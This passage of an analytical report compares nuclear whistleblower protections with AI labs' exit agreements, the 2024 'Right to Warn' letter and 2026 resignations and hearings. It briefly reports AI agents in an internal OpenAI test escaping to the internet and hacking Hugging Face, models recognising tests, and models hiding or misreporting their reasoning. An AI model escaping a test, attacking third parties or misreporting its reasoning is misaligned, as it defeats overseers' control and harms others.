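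The NRC had its own chances to catch the problem. Its independent inspector general found that NRC staff at the plant had access in 2000 to a report with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. In 2002 the inspector general also concluded that the NRC had let the plant keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. A report is only useful if someone at the regulator understands it and is willing to act on it even when that is expensive for the company. Anyone proposing to run AI labs like nuclear plants would have to plan for this.

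### Hardly anyone proves retaliation

The harshest criticism of the NRC concerns how it treats people who report. The Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'* found that nuclear plant workers filed 687 retaliation complaints with the NRC between 2010 and 2016. The NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none. A 1993 study by the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had investigated only 44 of 609 complaints over about five years, and that seven had led to enforcement action.

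The NRC replied that it accepts complaints on very little evidence but needs far more to find a company at fault. It also said that workers and companies had settled more than a quarter of the cases before any investigation. Both points are fair, but they don't fully explain why none of the 687 workers won. The Department of Labor, which also settles many cases, upheld about 2% of whistleblower complaints from all industries over roughly the same period. At that rate, about 13 of the nuclear workers would have won.

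Two cases suggest that retaliation is hard to prove to the NRC. Marilyn Lingle, who measured radiation on scrap metal at the closed Zion plant in Illinois, complained that managers had punished her for raising safety concerns. NRC investigators agreed with her, but the agency rejected their findings after a review with its lawyers. Chris Mikusko, a security worker at the Palisades plant in Michigan, lost his job in 2013 after reporting security problems. The Department of Labor ordered the plant's owner to reinstate him, but the NRC found his complaint unsubstantiated. When the NRC later surveyed the plant's security department, every respondent said they did not feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

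The NRC does find other kinds of wrongdoing. Its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020* says roughly a third of the investigations closed that year substantiated the allegations. Retaliation is probably harder to prove because it depends on a manager's motive. Investigators can compare a false record with what happened, but a manager who wants to get rid of a troublesome engineer can usually find some fault in their work or include them in a restructuring.

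Recent figures show little improvement. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns that workers raised in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Only 41% of the complaints about reactors contained enough facts to suggest retaliation. In 83% of the closed complaints that did, the worker had withdrawn. Some of these workers may have found a better remedy elsewhere, but others may have given up.

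The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records 23 new retaliation investigations, up from 11 in 2021, and 25 completed ones. It does not report how many of the completed investigations found retaliation. *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), a commentary by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents nuclear companies, notes that earlier reports included the number of investigations that substantiated wrongdoing. Without that number, people outside the agency cannot easily tell whether the extra investigations are helping workers.

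Even when the NRC finds a violation of any kind, the penalty is often light. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025, 12 of which carried fines. The proposed fines totaled $203,400, or about $17,000 each, and none was for a company that runs a reactor. The NRC sees the many cases without fines as a good sign, because it often waives the fine when a company finds and fixes its own violation. That policy encourages companies to look for problems, but it is less reassuring in retaliation cases, where the company's managers are responsible for the violation.

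A worker who goes to the Department of Labor has a better chance of compensation but may wait years for it. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer for a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, lost his post on a waste treatment project in 2010 after raising safety concerns. The department did not decide his case within a year, so he went to federal court, and he settled for $4.1 million in 2015. Few engineers can afford to wait that long, which gives employers an advantage in settlement talks.

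Since 2004 the NRC has offered mediation to resolve retaliation complaints more quickly. In 2024 it made 18 offers, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. Billie Garde, a lawyer who has represented nuclear whistleblowers for decades, told the Better Government Association that workers often accept back pay and agree to leave or to stop talking about their safety concerns. A settlement that barred them from talking to the NRC would break the NRC's rules, but a worker who has left may have little reason to keep contacting the agency. The NRC must still examine the original safety problem after a settlement, but Garde says it often takes the problem less seriously once the person who reported it has gone.

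## OpenAI's exit agreements and what AI labs ask departing staff to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the terms of that promise. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Someone leaving OpenAI could lose millions of dollars for speaking about the kind of danger that licensing boards can fine engineers for failing to report.

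Piper (2024) exposed the agreements on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The same day, the software developer Willison (2024) quoted Piper's statement that former employees broke the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed.

### The exit papers

When employees resigned, OpenAI sent them a letter, followed by a contract called a General Release (OpenAI, 2024). According to the letter, they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, which were stakes in the company that they had received as part of their pay and had worked long enough to earn. But the contract became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

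A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. This one covered lawsuits over almost anything that had happened at work, including retaliation against whistleblowers, but it also restricted what people could say. Employees had to keep OpenAI's information confidential. They could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about the company in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This ban had no end date and no exception for true statements. Employees also had to keep the contract's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.

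In return, the contract only let employees keep the units they had already earned. If OpenAI proved they had broken these promises, it could take the units back and claim damages and legal costs.

Employees could still give information to state and federal agencies, though they had to give up any money for doing so. This exception was less useful than it would be in nuclear power, because no American agency licensed AI models or ran a programme like the NRC's for investigating safety reports about them. For many concerns about AI, only the public was likely to act, and the contract kept employees from raising them publicly.

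*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the secrecy clause also made it easy for outsiders to mistake former staff's silence for a lack of serious criticisms. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. That figure is rough because it comes from an incomplete list of former employees, and several people the post originally named replied that they had never signed.

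### Seven days to decide

In a second report, Vox published the documents and described how OpenAI had pressed people to sign them. One employee asked for another week to review the documents and learned that the deadline was seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI always extended the seven-day deadline when people pushed back. He also spoke to someone who drafts employment agreements for a living. This person defended much of what OpenAI did as standard practice, but thought seven days was highly unusual and unacceptable because it left too little time to consult a lawyer.

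One former employee found a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that the company organised. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their units on a stock market and had to wait for one of these sales. He would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them.

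### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting and governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he had come to believe the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful models, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies.

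Kokotajlo's first posts about leaving did not mention the exit agreement. It came up in May, when a LessWrong user called simeon_c suggested that donors might compensate him for refusing to sign. Kokotajlo confirmed that he had refused, and estimated that the equity he was giving up had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

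Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That is probably an exaggeration, because the LessWrong post lists three other former employees who were not bound, either because they refused to sign or because OpenAI never offered them the agreement. But Kokotajlo's refusal became public, and he could discuss the terms because he had never promised to keep them secret.

He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He could say he thought the company was reckless, but he could not publish an internal test result to show why.

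### Why earned equity is different

Many employers pay departing staff to sign an agreement. Suppose the weld engineer leaves a company with $1 million in vested shares and $200,000 in savings, and the company offers $50,000 in severance pay for a promise never to criticise it. An engineer who refuses keeps the $1.2 million and gives up only the severance pay.

Under OpenAI's terms, an engineer with $1.2 million would keep all of it by signing but lose $1 million of it, or about 83%, by refusing. Kokotajlo stood to lose almost exactly this proportion of what he owned.

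The two arrangements also differ in cost to the company. Paying 500 people $50,000 each to stay silent would cost $25 million, so a company would have some reason to ask only those whose silence mattered. OpenAI could ask everyone without paying anything. The threat also continued after the employee signed. If the engineer posted a criticism five years later, an ordinary company might demand its $50,000 back, but OpenAI could try to take back the full $1 million, which might have grown considerably by then.

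The exit letter cited a section of each employee's original grant agreement that required a release of claims, so employees had accepted that condition when they received their equity units. But someone who reads "release of claims" expects to give up the right to sue, and would be unlikely to guess that it includes a lifelong ban on criticism. The person who drafts employment agreements defended the general practice to Mowshowitz but did not think this interpretation was fair.

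A court might have refused to enforce the agreement. Beth Barnes, who signed it and went on to lead METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later got legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. But that possibility would have been little comfort to someone with a week to decide, because they could only be certain by risking the money and fighting OpenAI over it.

### OpenAI's response

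On 18 May, the day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said of its use, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

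Vox's documents make these statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers also let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of people it dismissed and decide who could sell in a tender offer. The signatures do not prove what Altman knew, because executives may sign long documents without reading every clause. Twelve former employees submitted a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), and one of them, Todor Markov, disputed Altman's account in a declaration.

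OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. The exception probably mattered most to senior staff, who had the bargaining power to negotiate a mutual clause. Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

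Some former employees doubted that the emails securely released them from the agreement. In some of the emails, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. The General Release also required both parties to sign any change, and an email from the company does not obviously meet that requirement. OpenAI told Vox that it expected former employees to remain able to sell their units "regardless of where they work", but it did not promise that they could sell regardless of what they said.

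Only five people had publicly confirmed their release at the time of the LessWrong post's count. This is weak evidence that OpenAI released few people, because others may have been released but not free to say so. One former employee replied that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on revealing the agreement. That person had to ask the company for permission to disclose this.

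### The complaint to the SEC

In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the agreements, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. They relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report counts as impeding it.

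According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC and that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements' secrecy clauses were themselves unlawful and that employees had to waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

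The General Release that Vox published let people give information to any federal agency, which weakens the first allegation, at least for that document. It is less clear on the second, because another clause forbade employees to disclose confidential information without written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer. A cautious employee might have wondered which clause applied to a document they wanted to show the SEC. The whistleblowers also submitted other agreements, which may have been stricter.

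The waiver of payments is the most obvious problem. The SEC (2023) charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, because its exit agreements made some employees give up whistleblower awards. The SEC did so even though the agreements said that employees could file complaints with agencies. Like Monolith, OpenAI was privately held, and its General Release allowed such complaints but included a similar waiver.

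Whether or not OpenAI broke Rule 21F-17, the rule protects only a narrow kind of warning. Suppose an employee learns that a lab skipped a safety test after telling investors it had completed it. The employee could report this to the SEC as possible fraud, and no contract could lawfully prevent the report. If the lab had told investors nothing about the test, skipping it might be just as dangerous but would probably not violate securities law. The rule would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper in either case. A company could comply with the rule by adding a clear exception for reports to the SEC and still forbid all public criticism.

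The NRC's rule on employment agreements has a similar limit, but the NRC at least wants reports of dangerous reactors. The SEC's job is to protect investors, who may profit from a product that endangers other people.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). AIWI, whose account runs into 2026, found no publicly disclosed action by the SEC. The SEC publishes its settlements, as it did with Monolith, so it probably has not penalised OpenAI over these agreements. It could still have investigated and closed the case without announcing it.

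The complaint brought political pressure. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and the number of employees who had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. His staff had requested the agreements in July but had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI replied publicly that it had voided the nondisparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents.

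### Anthropic and the other labs

In July 2024 it became public that Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said people who had signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. AIWI's account does not mention any threat to vested equity, so these agreements may have resembled the ordinary severance offer in the example above. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, changed its practice only after OpenAI's terms had caused a scandal.

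Employees can easily miss such terms while they are still at a company, because a ban on criticism can appear in papers they first see when they leave, not in the contract they signed on joining.

Outsiders know much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, grades companies on whether they have publicly stated that confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. In the scores that AIWI reports, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI received 0. A zero means that the company has disclosed no such protection. Meta and xAI may or may not use terms like OpenAI's old ones, which OpenAI kept hidden for years. Google scored higher, but some DeepMind staff objected to their confidentiality terms in 2026.

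### Published policies on raising concerns

By January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. OpenAI put its Raising Concerns Policy on its website in October 2024, saying the policy had existed for some time, and expanded it in January 2026.

The policy describes how employees can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. In 2024 the company told senators that its employee handbook allowed reports to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". These provisions give staff a right to warn but do not require them to. Like the Illinois Whistleblower Act, they do not cover disclosures to journalists or the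 public, so they would not have covered Kokotajlo's public criticism.

AIWI says the policy's protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce, and that it is unclear how independent the people investigating a complaint are of the company's executives and lawyers. Warren's office asked OpenAI which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. Handbook promises are hard to enforce, so an employee would be safer with the same words in the contract.

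### What confidentiality can justify

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. They spend heavily on research that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. Publishing some details could also be dangerous, such as how to steal a model or use it to make a weapon. Customers and suppliers share information with a lab on the understanding that its staff will not pass it on. The General Release says that employment creates "a relationship of trust" over confidential information. Some people who admired Kokotajlo's refusal still defended ordinary confidentiality agreements. One commenter in the thread about compensating him had signed at least three with OpenAI and considered them reasonable, but thought nondisparagement agreements were much more of a problem.

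These arguments support a confidentiality clause that covers code, research methods, security measures and customers' data. They are weaker support for a clause as broad as OpenAI's, which defines secret information to include "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". An employee could hardly explain why a lab's approach to safety was inadequate without mentioning its practices.

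They do not support the other two restrictions. A person can call a company reckless without revealing a trade secret, and defamation law lets a company sue over damaging falsehoods. OpenAI was not paying its departing staff anything new, so it did not need secrecy to stop the next person to leave from demanding the same amount, which is why employers sometimes hide severance terms. Hiding the contract mainly prevented people from learning that former staff had promised not to criticise the company.

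Dropping the ban on criticism may change less than it seems. Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties for disparaging OpenAI had never affected her decisions, and that confidentiality agreements did more to stop researchers from criticising labs, because most of what they know about the labs comes from inside. Labs can also punish critics informally, by becoming less willing to work with them or making life harder for their friends still at the lab. This is only Barnes's experience, and she had already sold her equity, but it fits Kokotajlo's position after he refused to sign.

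Barnes wanted labs to protect employees who report safety concerns, even if they disclose confidential information to do so. She also liked a colleague's suggestion that labs mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and let employees attach anonymous public objections to them. An employee could then warn that a promise was unreliable without publishing the research behind it. The public would still have to decide whether to believe an anonymous objection without evidence.

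## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and the public warnings since

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former AI lab employees called on AI companies to let staff warn about the risks of AI, in public if necessary, without punishing them. The proposals in their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went further than OpenAI had twelve days earlier, when it told former employees that it would drop its ban on criticism.

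Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the seven who gave their names had left OpenAI or DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. All four signatories who were still at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. This pattern fits the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation, though the anonymous signatories may have had other reasons for avoiding publicity.

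Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google the year before to speak freely about AI. Their support showed that leading experts took the risks seriously, but the three men could not confirm what was happening inside OpenAI.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said the companies also have financial reasons to avoid oversight. In their view, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them properly, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns outside the company.

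The signatories said that whistleblower law did not solve this problem because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Suppose that in 2024 a lab's tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the lab released it anyway with weak safeguards. An employee might have believed the release could kill thousands of people and still have struggled to name a law it broke. In a state that protected only reports of illegality, the lab could have fired that employee for calling a government agency, while an employee who reported a manager for faking invoices would have had more legal protection.

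This fairly described most American law at the time. Even the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which now covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", only gained that wording in January 2025. The law for nuclear workers also protects reports of violations, but AI labs had far fewer rules to violate than nuclear plants do.

Warnings about lawful conduct are harder to protect than reports of crimes, because a court can't assess them by comparing the conduct with the law. Somebody has to decide whether the employee is reporting a real danger or disagreeing with company strategy. The letter does not define "risk-related" concerns, and its examples of risk range from worsening inequality to human extinction.

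### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticising it over risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This would have ruled out OpenAI's exit terms. The principle binds the company but does not require employees to speak. Its financial protection is fairly narrow because it covers only vested benefits, and people who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit unvested shares.

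The second principle would require the company to set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. With an ordinary hotline, employees have to trust the company not to trace them. The principle would not require employees to use the channel, or the people receiving a report to investigate it or reply. By contrast, the NRC has a programme for investigating what nuclear workers tell it.

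Under the third principle, companies would "support a culture of open criticism" and give employees another freedom, to raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. This exception is narrower than a typical confidentiality agreement, since a habit of skipping safety tests, for example, is unlikely to count as a trade secret. But the signatories did not say who would decide what counts as a trade secret, and a company could claim to support open criticism while passing over its critics for promotion.

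The fourth principle, which goes furthest, would commit a company not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". In return, the signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should keep their freedom to take concerns to the public.

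NSPE also expects engineers to try internal channels first, but then requires them to report a danger to the authorities. The letter's conditions apply only to people who choose to speak, so an employee who discovered a serious danger and told nobody would not break any of the four principles. None of the signatories accepted an obligation to warn or proposed a penalty for silence.

That omission made sense in June 2024. A duty to warn would have been harsh on someone who could lose millions of dollars for speaking, and no regulator had the job of receiving the warning. But the letter left the decision to each employee's conscience and finances. If everyone who knew about a danger preferred to keep quiet, the public would not learn about it even if companies honoured all four principles.

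### What the companies accepted

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. It also cited its anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections were sensible but strongly opposed the fourth principle. He argued that it would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they thought best, which could be dangerous even if they meant well. The signatories had partly anticipated this objection by requiring people to try other channels first, but they did not say who would judge whether those channels had failed. An employee convinced of a danger might decide that very quickly. Achiam would have preferred a narrower request to protect staff who discuss risks without revealing secrets. Companies would have accepted that more easily,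 but employees would have been unable to show the public any evidence.

The labs have since adopted parts of the first three principles. OpenAI dropped its standard nondisparagement terms and published a policy that lets staff report to government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which set out how it would manage dangerous models, Anthropic promised that no nondisparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause existed. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the official in charge of it. Anthropic met much of the first principle, but a channel to its own official falls short of the second, which calls for a channel that also reaches regulators and an independent organisation.

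Google only began removing its nondisparagement clause from new contracts in 2026. Meta and xAI have published no comparable promise. No lab seems to have accepted the letter's fourth principle, so staff who publish confidential evidence of a danger still depend on whatever protection the law gives them.

### Resigning in public

Several researchers have since issued public warnings when they resigned. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter in which he wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He added that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example of a safety rule it had broken. Two days later Zoë Hitzig announced in *The New York Times* that she had left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She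 feared that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Neither needed to reveal a secret, since Sharma wrote in general terms and anyone could see the advertisements.

Jacob Coxon reached far more people when he resigned from Anthropic that September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, when Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

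Coxon said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked equity he had already earned, Coxon would not have been helped by the letter's first principle. Giving up the Anthropic equity is some evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right, and makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote Anthropic's products.

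Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He said that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but in his first warning he objected to the direction of an industry, while the engineers at BART and Thiokol objected to a particular train control system and a particular launch. By his own account, he had no misconduct at Anthropic to report, so a law that protects reports of illegality would have done little for him. NSPE's overruled-judgment rule might not have applied either, because he did not describe a manager rejecting his advice about a specific danger.

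Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) considers this support the main difference from earlier resignations. The support made it much harder to portray Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, although the three may simply have shared the beliefs that draw many people to work at Anthropic.

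### What lawmakers did

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within three days. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" that lets people shut down an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

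Other politicians were less persuaded. Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Pentagon also rejected the warning, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

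The senior Democrat's reaction points to a weakness in warnings of this kind. A legislator can ask an independent engineer to inspect a cracked weld, but has no similar way to check a prediction about the end of the decade, and so has to decide whether to trust the person making it.

Coxon was more specific on 5 October, when the New York City Council held a hearing on ten bills to regulate AI. He testified that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). A regulator could investigate that claim using the companies' records. He also said he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI if the industry continued on its current path.

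Coxon came voluntarily, but the council had subpoenaed the other two former researchers, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. A subpoena obliges a person to testify, so for one afternoon the two men had something like the duty of candour in Britain's Hillsborough bill. A subpoena can also help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because they can say the law required them to answer.

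Kokotajlo told the council that AI agents in an internal OpenAI test had reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that "it took days for OpenAI to find out". The allegation was serious, but he had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so this was not something he had seen at work. People who resign to warn the public can speak more freely, but their inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

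The council also questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena. Council speaker Julie Menin asked the representatives to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know, and said that a chance of 1%, 10% or 20% would be equally unacceptable, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. That statement may be more useful than a percentage, because OpenAI employees could cite it as a public standard if they later saw the company train a model without such a case.

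### The dispute at DeepMind

Before he left, Turner opposed Google's plan to supply AI to the Pentagon. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he first lobbied senior colleagues and then messaged DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sending him 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Turner told the council that Google signed the contract while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. By his account, he did not receive an answer in time.

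Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, also left in 2026 over military work. She objected mainly to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act, and later tried but failed to persuade executives. She then criticised Google publicly despite having signed a lifetime nondisparagement agreement. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

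On 3 November *The Washington Post* reported that other DeepMind staff were objecting to the same agreement. The dispute was chiefly about the agreement's ban on criticism, though headlines called it a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many staff had accepted the ban as a condition of getting the job, and that dozens joined an internal discussion group about it. Some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One anonymous employee said that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

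Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the ban against people who had left. It had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed existing ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. That week an executive gave the company's British staff the same assurance about former employees.

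This assurance is better than a threat to sue, but Google could change its plans, and the assurance doesn't cover current employees who criticise the company. Some of OpenAI's former employees had similar doubts about the emails they received in 2024. Google could settle the matter by amending the old contracts.

The letter's first principle might not have protected Liguori either, because it covers only criticism over risk. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she left because of current military contracts rather than fears of an AI apocalypse. The letter's examples of risk don't include military use. A company that promised to allow "risk-related" criticism could argue that hers was political, an argument it couldn't use if the clause didn't forbid criticism.

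### Two dozen anonymous sources

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen people. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. They also said the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

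Neither company's reply contradicted the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

The number of sources is the best reason to take the report seriously, since one unhappy employee could not have produced it. Public evidence also supports some of the report's claims. An unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so the labs plainly had more capable systems than they were selling. The Hugging Face hack had shown that an unreleased model could get out of a test and do harm.

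The article is less useful as a guide to action. Mills describes her sources as familiar with the debates, and some of them worked outside the companies. Readers cannot tell how many had seen the test results themselves and how many had heard about them from colleagues. The article does not name the models that were hard to control or describe the tests in enough detail for an outsider to judge them, so a regulator who read it would know to ask questions but not which records to request.

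### What each route costs

Coxon's resignation gave the public a named person to question in a council chamber. He lost his salary, his Anthropic equity and his access to the company's models. These losses may have made him more believable, but a system that relies on such losses will produce warnings mostly from people who can afford them. Many employees cannot give up a job or a work visa to warn the public.

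Mills's sources kept their jobs and access, so they could warn her again about the next model. Their employers might still try to identify them, and the public cannot question them or weigh their motives. Anonymity also makes it easier to exaggerate. A reporter who speaks to two dozen people can compare their accounts, but readers have to trust that she did.

Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry under their own names and stayed at Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that some researchers can do this because very few people have their skills, and competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other staff told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some state bills. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also cancelled a planned $25 million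 donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. More than 1,000 people signed a 2026 petition calling for slower AI development, which suggests that open dissent had become much safer than when four OpenAI employees hid their names in 2024.

This freedom depends on being hard to replace. It probably protects a junior tester or a contractor less, though they may be just as likely to notice a danger. It also applies more clearly to opinions than to evidence. OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though the facts of that case differ from those of Hubinger's posts.

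Through a formal channel, an employee can share evidence that the other routes leave out, such as test results, with a board member or an agency without publishing it, and may have legal protection for doing so. This may do the employee little harm if the report stays confidential, but the public usually learns nothing unless the recipient acts or the employee gives up and goes to the press. The complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts became widely known only because the press reported it. Some internal warnings at the labs have probably worked, but outsiders would rarely hear about those.

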